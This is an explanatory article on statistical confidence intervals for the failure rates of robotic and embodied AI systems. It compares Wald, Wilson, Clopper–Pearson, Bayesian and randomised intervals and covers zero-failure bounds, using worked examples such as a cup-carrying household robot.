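# Confidence intervals for the failure rates of multi-stage robotic and embodied AI systems

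## What is the failure rate of a multi-stage robot system?

A robot's failure rate is the probability that an attempt at a task fails under stated conditions. Engineers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by running the robot repeatedly and counting the failures. Because each run on physical hardware takes time and supervision, they often stop after a few dozen. A confidence interval is a range computed from the count that allows for chance variation in a small number of trials. For a robot that failed in 4 of 10 trials, one common method gives a range of 17% to 69%.

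A multi-stage robot system, or compound embodied AI system, is a physical machine whose behaviour comes from several components or stages working together, at least one of them learned from data. For example, a household robot might have to find a cup on a kitchen counter, grasp it, carry it to the dining table and place it on a mat. A vision model locates the cup, a learned policy (a model that turns camera images into arm movements) directs the grasp, and ordinary navigation software drives the wheels. Finding, grasping, carrying and placing are the stages, and each has its own pass condition. The robot passes the grasping stage, for instance, once the cup has stayed off the counter for two seconds. One attempt at the whole job is an end-to-end trial, also called a rollout or an episode.

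Knowing which stage failed does not tell us which component was at fault. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, discuss a very similar chore in which the gripper closes without securing the cup. The cause may be an out-of-date position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or a movement that came too late. A system can also fail when every component works as specified. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in compound software systems, none of them involving robots. They describe a document-search and answering system that gave poor answers for eleven days before anyone noticed, while every component passed its health checks. The cup robot could fail in the same way if its vision model is accurate to two centimetres, as specified, but its grasping policy needs accuracy to one. For this reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026)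 treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system. The failure rate that matters to the robot's owner is likewise the rate over end-to-end trials.

### What a tester must fix first

The failure rate of a multi-stage robot system is undefined until the tester specifies what counts as a failure, the conditions that the trials sample, the unit, the time limit, and the rules on retries and human help.

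Observers can disagree about whether a trial failed. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated over the table for a few seconds, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three called this a failure and one a success. The result can also depend on when success is checked. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a trial as successful if the goal condition holds at any timestep, but *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports policies that reach a successful state and then undo it before the episode ends. A robot that sets a cup on a mat and then sweeps it off passes under the any-timestep rule but fails if the check comes at the end. Automatic scoring can also be wrong. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of 200 simulated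 scenes registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a robot that did nothing would have had a 2.5% success rate.

Test conditions can change the failure rate more than disagreements over scoring do. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tested a policy that moves a cube onto a tray. It succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts from starting positions set by hand, but in only 28 of 47 when it ran continuously with no one resetting the scene between attempts. The study is small, but the observed failure rate rose from 0% to 40% with the same policy on the same arm. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found a comparable spread within a single test of shirt folding. Both of their policies always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of arrangements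 tested.

The task is the natural unit for measuring the failure rate of a robot that does separate jobs, but the hour may suit a robot that runs all day, and the mile may suit a vehicle. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) ran its own model and a rival, π0.5, for an hour each on a humanoid robot doing logistics work. It counted an intervention whenever a task cycle ran out of time or an operator had to stop the robot. The company's model completed 124 tasks, a success rate of 82.7%, and needed an intervention every 137 seconds on average, or about 26 in the hour. π0.5 completed 19 tasks, a success rate of 19.6%, with about 78 interventions. The rival failed three times as often per hour but 4.6 times as often per task, because it attempted fewer tasks in the hour. The company was testing its own product, but the two ratios would differ for any pair of models that attempted different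 numbers of tasks per hour.

A time limit is part of the definition of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a policy as failing if it has not reached the success threshold when the time horizon runs out. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the robot has 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt and 600 to assemble a box, and an espresso made within 200 seconds still counts as a failure if the robot spills the coffee. The effect of a longer limit is hard to predict. In *Body and Soul* (2026), ten simulated runs ended because planning took too long. When the researchers repeated them with a planning limit of 600 seconds instead of 180, two succeeded, raising total successes from 139 to 141 out of 200. In *MotorMind* (2026), average success was 66.7% with a limit of either 300 or 450 seconds, 50.0% with 900 seconds and 60.0% with an hour, though these differences may be partly due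 to chance.

Retries can greatly reduce the failure rate. *FAR* (2026), on recovery from failed attempts, allows up to five attempts per episode. If each attempt independently failed 40% of the time, all five would fail only about 1% of the time. But when a robot has misjudged where a cup is, its retries are not independent, so the real gain may be much smaller. Human help can also lower the failure rate, since a robot that a person rescues twice a day may still finish every job.

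We can compare three definitions of success using ten imagined trials of the cup robot. "Delivered at all" requires only that the cup ends up on the mat. "On time, unaided" sets a limit of 120 seconds and rules out human help, but allows retries. "Clean first try" also rules out retries and damage.

| Trial | What happened | Delivered at all | On time, unaided | Clean first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
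| 1–4 | Cup on the mat within 100 s, no mishap | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | First grasp missed, second held; 104 s | pass | pass | fail |
| 6 | Long search; cup on the mat after 150 s | pass | fail | fail |
| 7 | Cup on the mat after 80 s, but the arm knocked a glass to the floor and broke it | pass | pass | fail |
| 8 | Robot stuck in a doorway until a person freed it; 110 s | pass | fail | fail |
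| 9 | Robot never found the cup and stood still | fail | fail | fail |
| 10 | Robot dropped the cup on the way and broke it | fail | fail | fail |
| **Failure rate** | | **2/10 = 20%** | **4/10 = 40%** | **6/10 = 60%** |

A reader cannot tell from a confidence interval which of these rates the tester meant. From here on, the cup robot fails if it does not deliver the cup on time and without help.

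### Failing the task and causing harm

Task failure and harm are different events, so a tester has to count them separately. The cup robot broke something in trials 7 and 10, but trial 7 still counts as a success because the delivery was on time. In trial 9 the robot stood still, so it failed without causing harm. *SafeStage* (2026) defines the success rate (SR) as the share of trials that reach the goal, and the violation rate (VR) as the share that break a safety condition, whether or not they reach the goal. It splits SR into the rates of safe successes (SSR) and unsafe successes (USR), so SR = SSR + USR. If breakage counts as the violation, the cup robot's SR is 6/10, its SSR 5/10, its USR 1/10 and its VR 2/10.

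Current robot policies often break safety rules even when they complete the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 policies in simulation. The fifteen that succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop trials broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of those trials. Across 18,000 trials, 58% of the failures and 22% of the successes involved a violation, so success makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule it out. *SafeManip* (2026) found a similar pattern. Each time a safety-relevant situation arose, the risk of a violation was roughly 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed trials as in successful ones, but it was never zero in successful trials.

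A violation in such benchmarks is much less serious than an injury. Violations of Fan and colleagues' rules include exceeding 200 newtons of contact force and pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres, and simulators only approximate contact forces. In Fan and colleagues' small pilot on a real arm, which checked fewer rules, 4 of the 26 successful trials were unsafe.

A low violation rate can also mislead, because a robot can avoid violations by doing nothing. In one test condition of *MANIGUARD* (2026), all 165 trials were free of violations, but none completed the task. The benchmark therefore has a separate figure for trials that count as safe only because the robot never engaged with the task.

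### The binomial model

Once the tester has fixed the criterion and the conditions, each trial is a yes-or-no event, and the usual model for a count of such events is the binomial. Write p for the true failure rate, n for the number of trials and X for the number of failures. Then

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. Suppose that p is 0.3 and n is 10. Three failures is the likeliest result, yet it turns up in only 27% of test campaigns (a campaign being one complete set of n trials). In 15% of campaigns the robot fails once or not at all, and in another 15% it fails five times or more. One team could report 10% and another 50% for the same robot, and neither would have made a mistake.

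This scatter is sampling error. Its typical size, the standard deviation of the observed rate X/n, is √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 14 percentage points here and would be about 5 points with 100 trials. Halving it takes four times as many trials.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another. Testers can check their logs for signs that this is false. Telrandhe and Sharma found that placement attempts right after a failed placement succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 60% for all placement attempts. This shows no sign that failures cluster, although a moderate tendency could easily go undetected in 13 attempts. Sometimes the test design itself makes trials dependent. *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) reports 90 records from three robots over thirty rounds, but presents its success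 rates only as descriptions because each robot's policy and learning carried over between rounds. Trials that share a robot or an object usually require a wider interval.

The binomial model also assumes that p is the same in every trial. The cups can still vary. If the robot fails with 10% of mugs and 50% of wine glasses, and the tester tosses a coin before each trial to choose between them, then every trial has a 30% chance of failure and the model holds for that mix. Drift is a worse problem. A shirt-folding policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from a set of starting arrangements, but in 0 of 8 from the same arrangements after the lab was reorganized. If the chance of success had still been 65%, eight straight failures would have had a probability of about 1 in 4,400. Pooling all 28 trials would give a success rate of 46%, which is a poor estimate of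 the policy's success rate either before or after the reorganization.

### What the 95% refers to

A confidence interval method is a rule that assigns a range to every possible failure count. Its confidence level, say 95%, is the share of repeated campaigns in which the range is supposed to contain the true failure rate. The actual share is the method's coverage, which can differ from the confidence level, partly because failures come in whole numbers. The robot from the earlier example has p = 0.3 and runs ten trials. If a method's ranges contain 0.3 after one to six failures but not after any other count, its coverage is the combined probability of those six counts, 96%. If the range after one failure also misses 0.3, coverage drops to 84%, even if the method's stated confidence level is 95%.

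The 95% therefore describes how often the method would produce a range containing the true failure rate over many repeated campaigns. After four failures in ten trials, the range from 17% to 69% either contains the cup robot's true failure rate or does not, so 95% is not the probability that it does. Nor is 95% the share of later campaigns whose observed rates will fall inside that range. The range also accounts only for sampling error. If the scorer is faulty, or the customer's kitchen is unlike the test kitchen, the failure rate the customer experiences may lie well outside the range, and more trials of the same kind will not correct this.

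A two-sided 95% interval usually splits the permitted error evenly, so the true rate lies above the interval in about 2.5% of campaigns and below it in another 2.5%. Someone deciding whether to let the robot carry hot drinks past a child worries only that the true rate is above it. They can use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which the true failure rate exceeds in at most 5% of campaigns. This bound is lower than the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval from the same data, which is effectively a one-sided 97.5% bound. A claim of "at most 20%, with 95% confidence" is therefore ambiguous unless its author specifies whether the limit is a one-sided bound or the upper end of a two-sided interval.

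Bayesian statistics allows a probability statement about the rate itself, but it requires a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each possible rate is before the test. The analyst updates the prior with the test counts, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand. For two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials, they calculate a probability of 0.11 that the second policy is actually better.

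For the cup robot's four failures in ten trials, a uniform prior gives a 95% credible interval of 17% to 69%, which matches the confidence interval to the nearest per cent. A different prior would give a different interval. If an earlier version of the robot had failed in 2 of 50 trials, and the team gave those trials the same weight as the new ones, the mean estimate of the failure rate would fall from 42% to about 11%. A sceptic who regards the new version as a different machine would reject that prior, and ten trials are too few to show who is right.

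## Which interval suits a handful of independent trials?

Suppose a robot fails once in 20 independent trials. The observed failure rate is 5%, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate ranges from 15% to 25%, depending on the method. Six methods are in common use. Their formulas use the number of failures X, the number of trials n and the observed rate p̂ = X/n. Some also use z = 1.96, the number of standard deviations from the mean within which 95% of a normal distribution lies.

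### Six intervals for one failure in 20

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks. It treats the observed rate as normally distributed and uses that same observed rate to estimate its standard deviation:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.0487,

which runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. A failure rate can't be negative, so testers usually replace the lower end with zero.

The Wilson interval also relies on the normal distribution, but it doesn't estimate the standard deviation from the data. For each candidate failure rate p, it uses the standard deviation that p itself would imply, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard deviations. If the true rate were 23.6%, for example, the standard deviation would be 9.5 percentage points, and an observed 5% would be exactly 1.96 standard deviations too low. So 23.6% is the upper end. Solving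 for both ends gives

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)),

or 0.9% to 23.6%. The range of 17% to 69% for the cup robot's four failures in ten was a Wilson interval.

The Agresti–Coull interval is a simpler approximation to the Wilson interval, with the same midpoint and at least the same width. The tester adds z²/2 imaginary failures and z²/2 imaginary successes, about two of each at 95% confidence, and then applies the Wald formula to the enlarged counts. For one failure in 20 trials, the adjusted rate is 2.92/23.84 = 12.3%, and the interval is −0.9% to 25.4%.

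The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly, with no normal approximation. Its upper end is the failure rate at which one failure or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.025, so p = 24.9%.

Its lower end is the failure rate at which the probability of one or more failures is 2.5%. Solving 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025 gives p of about 0.1%. Spreadsheets and statistical software can compute both ends from the Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The lower end is the 2.5% point of Beta(X, n − X + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5% point of Beta(X + 1, n − X).

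The two Bayesian intervals also come from Beta distributions. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution after the test is Beta(X + a, n − X + b), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), leads to Beta(2, 20) and an interval of 1.2% to 23.8%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), favours rates near 0% and 100% and leads to Beta(1.5, 19.5) and an interval of 0.5% to 21.1%. Lu (2020) prefers the uniform prior in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, arguing that the Jeffreys prior gives undue weight to the two extremes. With 20 trials, choosing the uniform prior raises the upper end by almost three points.

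The table lists the six intervals, together with each method's coverage when the true failure rate is 5%.

| Method | 95% interval after 1 failure in 20 | Failure counts whose interval contains 5% | Coverage if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −4.6% to 14.6% | 1 to 4 | 63.9% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0 to 2 | 92.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | −0.9% to 25.4% | 0 to 3 | 98.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0 to 3 | 98.4% |
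| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0 to 2 | 92.5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.5% to 21.1% | 0 to 3 | 98.4% |

### Why the Wald interval fails

Anyone can check the Wald figure by hand. If the true failure rate is 5%, a campaign of 20 trials has no failures with probability 0.95²⁰ = 35.8%. In that case p̂ is zero, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, which misses the true rate. After one, two, three or four failures, the Wald interval does contain 5%. After five it starts at 6.0%, so it misses again. The coverage is therefore the combined probability of one to four failures:

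37.7% + 18.9% + 6.0% + 1.3% = 63.9%.

The nominal 95% interval misses the true failure rate here in more than a third of campaigns. Almost all of these misses dangerously understate it, because the interval contains only a failure rate of zero, as if the robot never failed.

Extreme counts like this are common in robotics. In *VoLo*, Chen, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) ran eleven robot-control systems on simulated household and reasoning tasks, with three episodes per task, and grouped the results into 15 categories of 21 to 30 episodes each. Of the 165 success rates, 48 are exactly 0%. The Wald interval would have zero width for all 48, wrongly implying that 21 to 30 episodes are enough to prove that a system can never succeed.

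More trials do not reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the Wald interval's coverage for many combinations of n and p and found that it jumps erratically. When the true rate is 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval after a single failure gets shorter as n grows, and its upper end moves from just above 0.5% at 591 trials to just below it at 592. The interval then misses the true rate whenever a campaign has exactly one failure, which happens in about 15% of campaigns of that size.

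Brown and colleagues show that the Wald interval's coverage can fall to about 87.5%, however large n is, even when the expected numbers of failures and successes are both at least five. Textbooks often call the interval safe under that condition, which a tester can't verify because it depends on the unknown true rate. Even at a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials but only 91.9% with 40. The statisticians who replied to the article disagreed with it on other matters, but none defended the Wald interval.

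### How Clopper–Pearson guarantees its coverage

The Clopper–Pearson method in effect tests every possible failure rate. Each test rejects its rate if the observed failure count would be improbably low or high at that rate, with at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly rejecting it on each side. The interval consists of all the rates that are not rejected. Whatever the true rate is, its test rejects it in at most 5% of campaigns, so the interval contains it in at least 95%.

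The actual coverage is usually higher than 95% because failures come in whole numbers. In a test of a 5% failure rate with 20 trials, zero failures has a probability of 35.8%, far above the 2.5% allowed in each tail, so no count is low enough to reject. Three or more failures has a probability of 7.5%, also above the limit, but four or more has a probability of 1.6%, so the test rejects only at four or more failures. It therefore rejects a true 5% rate 1.6% of the time, rather than the allowed 5%, and coverage is 98.4%.

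No other method that assigns one fixed interval to each count could do much better in this case. The probability of three failures is 6.0%. Coverage is 98.4% if the interval after three failures includes the 5% rate, and 92.5% if it doesn't. Every sensible method gives one of these two figures, so they are the only ones in the table apart from Wald's.

The "mid-P" version of Clopper–Pearson is a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed result. For one failure in 20, its upper limit solves (1 − p)²⁰ + ½ · 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.025, and the interval is 0.3% to 22.3%. It no longer guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its coverage tends to be closer to 95% on average. Agresti and Coull (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion: Comment*, regard a mid-P approach as nearly a gold standard for problems of this kind.

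### At least 95%, or about 95%?

Statisticians disagree about how often a 95% confidence interval should contain the true failure rate (its coverage). Some require coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is, while others accept coverage close to 95%, which may be a little lower at some rates if it is a little higher at others.

Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For larger samples, where Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull are very similar, they recommend Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest. Averaged over all possible true rates, the coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals is very close to 95% even with few trials.

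At some failure rates, coverage falls well below the average. If a robot's true failure rate is just under 0.9%, the Wilson interval from 20 trials contains it only when there are no failures, which happens in about 84% of campaigns. After one failure, the interval starts at 0.9%, which is slightly too high. This error is fairly harmless, since it makes a very reliable robot look a little worse than it is. The Jeffreys interval's error is more worrying, because its upper end is too low after a run without failures. Brown and colleagues correct both errors by adjusting a few of the limits. For the Jeffreys interval after no failures, they use the Clopper–Pearson upper end instead.

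Two of the published replies defend the strict reading. George Casella objects that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%", and adds that computers can now find the shortest intervals that keep the guarantee. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argue that too little coverage is worse than too much, just as anyone would prefer a fortune teller who is right more often than advertised to one who is right less often. They also tested two intervals that guarantee coverage but are less cautious than Clopper–Pearson. With 25 trials, the Jeffreys interval was at most 2.5 percentage points shorter than these, which they considered a small sacrifice for the guarantee.

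In their rejoinder, Brown and colleagues answer that the guaranteed intervals can be 8% to 10% longer than the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals, which they consider more than negligible. The two sides are describing much the same gap, since 2.5 points is about 7% of an interval roughly 37 points wide. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, making up a difference of 8% to 10% takes about 17% to 21% more trials. A robot team that can run 25 trials in a day would need four or five extra.

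The rejoinder's other argument is that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a strict guarantee gives a false sense of precision. This applies to robot testing, where trials are often not independent. But correlation between trials usually lowers the real coverage, so it is better to correct for the correlation than to use it as a reason to start with a method whose coverage may already be too low.

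The strict reading is most persuasive when someone will use only the upper limit. A two-sided interval can have about the right coverage overall even if it misses too often on one side and too rarely on the other. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the Wilson interval's errors on the two sides offset each other in this way, and that this may not be good enough for someone who relies on one limit.

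Suppose a customer will accept a robot only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 20%. After one failure in 20 trials, the Wilson bound is 19.6% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 21.6%. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% fails at most once in 6.9% of such campaigns, so a customer using the Wilson bound would accept it more often than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. With Clopper–Pearson, the customer would accept it only after no failures, which happens in 1.2% of campaigns. Clopper–Pearson protects the customer better, but a manufacturer whose robot has a true failure rate of 10% will have to repeat the test more often.

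### A bound that depends on a random draw

Adding a random number to the data is the only way to get exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. Statisticians have known about such randomised intervals for decades, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2005), in *Comment*, credit an article by Charles Geyer and Glen Meeden with reviving the discussion. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, brought the idea to robotics for policies that learn from human demonstrations, which researchers often evaluate with fewer than 50 real-world trials.

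Their method gives a lower bound on the success rate, which is equivalent to an upper bound on the failure rate. In terms of failures, the tester draws a random number V between 0 and 1 after counting x failures, and then finds the rate p at which

P(X ≤ x − 1) + V · P(X = x) = 0.05.

If V is 1, this is the ordinary one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Any smaller V counts only part of the probability of the observed result, which lowers the bound. The random fraction V fills the gaps between whole numbers of failures, so the method can use its full 5% error allowance. For the robot that fails 20% of the time, the randomised bound falls below 20% in exactly 5% of campaigns, compared with 1.2% for Clopper–Pearson.

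Randomising gives a tighter bound from the same trials. After one failure in 20, the randomised upper bound on the failure rate averages 18.6% over the possible draws, three percentage points below the Clopper–Pearson bound. Vincent and colleagues measure tightness by the expected shortage, the average amount by which a lower bound on the success rate falls short of the true rate. Among all lower bounds with at least 95% coverage, theirs has the smallest expected shortage at every true rate. With 50 trials, that shortage is at most 11.8 percentage points. The advantage over Clopper–Pearson is noticeable in small samples and shrinks as the number of trials grows.

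They also checked the coverage in simulation. For each of five manipulation tasks, they computed 100 bounds from 40 trials each and compared them with a success rate estimated from 1,000 trials. The bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the task. The 90% could be due to chance, because if the true coverage is 95%, there is about a 13% chance that at least one of five tasks would come out that low.

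The obvious objection is that the upper bound depends partly on a random draw that has nothing to do with the robot. Two laboratories that each observe one failure in 20 trials could report upper bounds of 14% and 21%, because the possible values run from 13.9% to 21.6%. After a run without failures, the draw gives an upper bound of 0% one time in 20, which amounts to a claim that the robot never fails. This is consistent with 95% coverage but indefensible as a statement about a particular robot. A team may also be tempted to draw again until the number looks good. Fixing the draw before testing prevents this, but two teams would still get different answers from identical counts.

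In practice, the random draw may not change the decision. Vincent and colleagues tested a robot that pours ice from a cup into a sink in a new setting. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, and their lower bound on the success rate was 64.1%, enough to claim at least 60% success. Another draw could have put the bound anywhere from about 64.0% to 66.2%. Clopper–Pearson gives the bottom of that range, so it would have supported the same claim.

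*Mathematical Background*, the documentation for their software, extends the method to two-sided intervals. Mid-P is the natural substitute that keeps most of the gain without the randomness, since it always sets V to ½. Its one-sided bound after one failure in 20 is 18.9%, very close to the randomised average. But it lacks the guarantee, and in the 20% example it would accept the robot as often as Wilson does.

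### How much the method matters

The next table gives the full width of the 95% interval, in percentage points, for three observed failure rates. Each cell lists the Wilson width first and the Clopper–Pearson width second. An observed rate of exactly 5% is impossible with 10 or 50 trials, so those two cells average the widths for the two nearest failure counts.

| Trials | 5% observed | 10% observed | 50% observed |
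|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.2 / 37.5 | 38.6 / 44.2 | 52.7 / 62.6 |
| 20 | 22.7 / 24.7 | 27.3 / 30.5 | 40.1 / 45.6 |
| 50 | 13.3 / 14.3 | 17.0 / 18.5 | 26.7 / 28.9 |
| 100 | 9.0 / 9.6 | 11.9 / 12.7 | 19.2 / 20.3 |
| 300 | 5.0 / 5.3 | 6.8 / 7.1 | 11.2 / 11.6 |

The choice between Clopper–Pearson and Wilson matters most with the fewest trials. The Clopper–Pearson interval is four to ten percentage points wider with 10 trials, but less than half a point wider with 300. At 20 trials, switching to Wilson narrows the interval by only two to six points, whereas running 30 more trials narrows it by at least nine points with either method.

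Intervals span fewer percentage points when failures are rare, which can be misleading because they are wider relative to the failure rate. After 15 failures in 300 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.1% to 8.1%. That is only five points, but a robot at the upper end would fail more than two and a half times as often as one at the lower end. With 150 failures in 300 trials, the interval is wider, at about 44% to 56%, but its upper end is only about 1.3 times its lower end.

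### Choosing a method

The Wilson interval is a good default for a research paper that reports how well a policy did. It works for any number of failures, including zero, has a simple formula and keeps its coverage reasonably close to 95%. Agresti and Coull prefer it to their own interval for practical use and recommend theirs for teaching. The Agresti–Coull interval is also fine for a quick calculation with more than 40 trials.

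One-sided Clopper–Pearson is the better choice when the interval supports a claim that a failure rate is below some limit, as in an acceptance test or a safety argument. An overoptimistic bound could put people at risk, which is worse than needing some extra trials because the bound is overcautious. Readers can also check the claim without knowing anything about the true rate or the tester's prior.

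A Bayesian interval suits a team that has relevant earlier data or needs a probability for the failure rate itself, for example to weigh the cost of a recall. The team should publish the prior and show how the result changes with a different one, because the prior has a visible effect with 20 trials. The randomised bound makes sense mainly for a company that runs many internal tests, where the long-run error rate matters more than any single result and someone can fix the random draws in advance. There is little reason to use the Wald interval for a handful of trials.

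Whatever the purpose, the team should choose the method before it sees the results. Otherwise, after one failure in 20 trials, it could lower the reported upper limit from 24.9% to 14.6% by switching methods.

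## What does a run of trials without failure show?

When a robot completes a series of trials without failing, its observed failure rate is 0%, but its true failure rate could be much higher. Robotics papers often report such runs. In *RESETTLE* (2026), which presents a method for helping robots recover from mistakes, two policies each pressed a button successfully in 20 of 20 trials. These results put an upper bound on how often each policy fails.

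### The zero-failure bound

A robot with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges every practising surgeon to learn the rule, so that nobody takes a record without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

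| Failure-free trials | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

After 20 trials without failure, each button-pressing policy could still fail on about one press in seven. The rule of three always gives a slightly higher estimate than the exact bound, so it is conservative.

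*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that none of the other popular frequentist interval methods leads to the rule. The one-sided Wilson bound, for instance, is about 2.7/n, which is slightly too low to guarantee 95% coverage.

Pooling trials from different tasks can make the bound look more informative than it is. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on real robots and reported success in all 1,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The trials covered eight tasks and two versions of the policy, and 13 of the 15 combinations had only 50 trials each. One of those 13 could fail 5.8% of the time, and if the other 14 never failed, the average failure rate over the 1,000 trials would still be only 0.29%. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Without retraining, success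 was 90% when the robot poured water instead of nuts, and 80% when it folded a towel of an unfamiliar shape.

The clean run must also include every trial in the campaign. In 500 trials, a robot that fails 5% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one streak of 59 successes. A tester who reported only that streak would claim a failure rate below 5%.

### How many clean trials a target needs

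To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most p, a tester needs n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) trials without failure, or roughly 3/p. If the test allows one or two failures, n must be large enough that a robot with failure rate p would have that few failures at most 5% of the time.

| Target failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
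| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

One failure raises the number of trials by nearly 60%, and two failures more than double it.

A zero-failure test needs the fewest trials to support a claim, but good robots often fail it. If the target failure rate is 1%, a robot with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The same robot would have a 97% chance of passing a test that allows two failures in 628 trials. A manufacturer must weigh the 329 extra trials against the risk of rejecting a good robot.

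The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose a team aims for 59 clean trials but, if one fails, continues to 93 and passes the robot if there are no more failures. A robot with a 5% failure rate would pass this combined test 7.5% of the time, although it would pass either plan on its own at most 5% of the time.

### Hours and miles

For a robot that runs continuously, the usual model is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures in a period of operation. If failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound of 3.00/T failures per hour. If T is measured in miles, the same formula gives a bound on failures per mile.

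Lei and colleagues' juice-making robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3.00/7 = 0.43 failures per hour, so the run is compatible with a failure every 2 hours and 20 minutes. To show a rate below one failure per 1,000 hours, the robot would have to run for about 3,000 hours without failing, or 125 days of continuous operation. For a vehicle, a bound of one failure per million miles requires three million miles without a failure.

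The constant rises from 3.00 with no failures to 4.74 with one and 6.30 with two. These values are half the 95% points of the chi-squared distribution with 2, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom. Lu gives the same formula as an approximation for rare events in n trials, with n in place of T.

The model assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, so one hour on each of 100 robots is as informative as 100 hours on one robot. Wear can make the constant-rate assumption false. For example, a gripper might never slip in its first 100 hours and then slip once every ten hours on average. If 100 new robots with this gripper each ran for an hour, none would slip, and the upper bound would be 0.03 per hour, less than a third of the later rate. If the rate only varies during the day, the bound still holds for the average rate over the hours tested.

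### Precision relative to the failure rate

An interval with a half-width of one percentage point is precise for a robot that fails 30% of the time, but useless for one that fails once in 1,000 trials. For the second robot, the interval would run from 0% to 1.1%, which includes both a failure rate of zero and one eleven times the true rate. A better measure of precision for rare failures is the relative margin of error, the half-width divided by the failure rate, which is 10 for the second robot.

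The relative margin depends mainly on how many failures the tester sees. Dividing the Wald half-width by p and solving for n gives

n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p),

where r is the relative margin. The expected number of failures, np, is therefore about 3.84/r² when p is small. A margin of half the failure rate takes about 15 failures, and a margin of a tenth takes about 384. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, those 15 failures would take about 15,000 trials, five times as many as a clean run that puts the rate below 1 in 1,000. The clean run is cheaper because it says nothing about how far below 1 in 1,000 the rate is.

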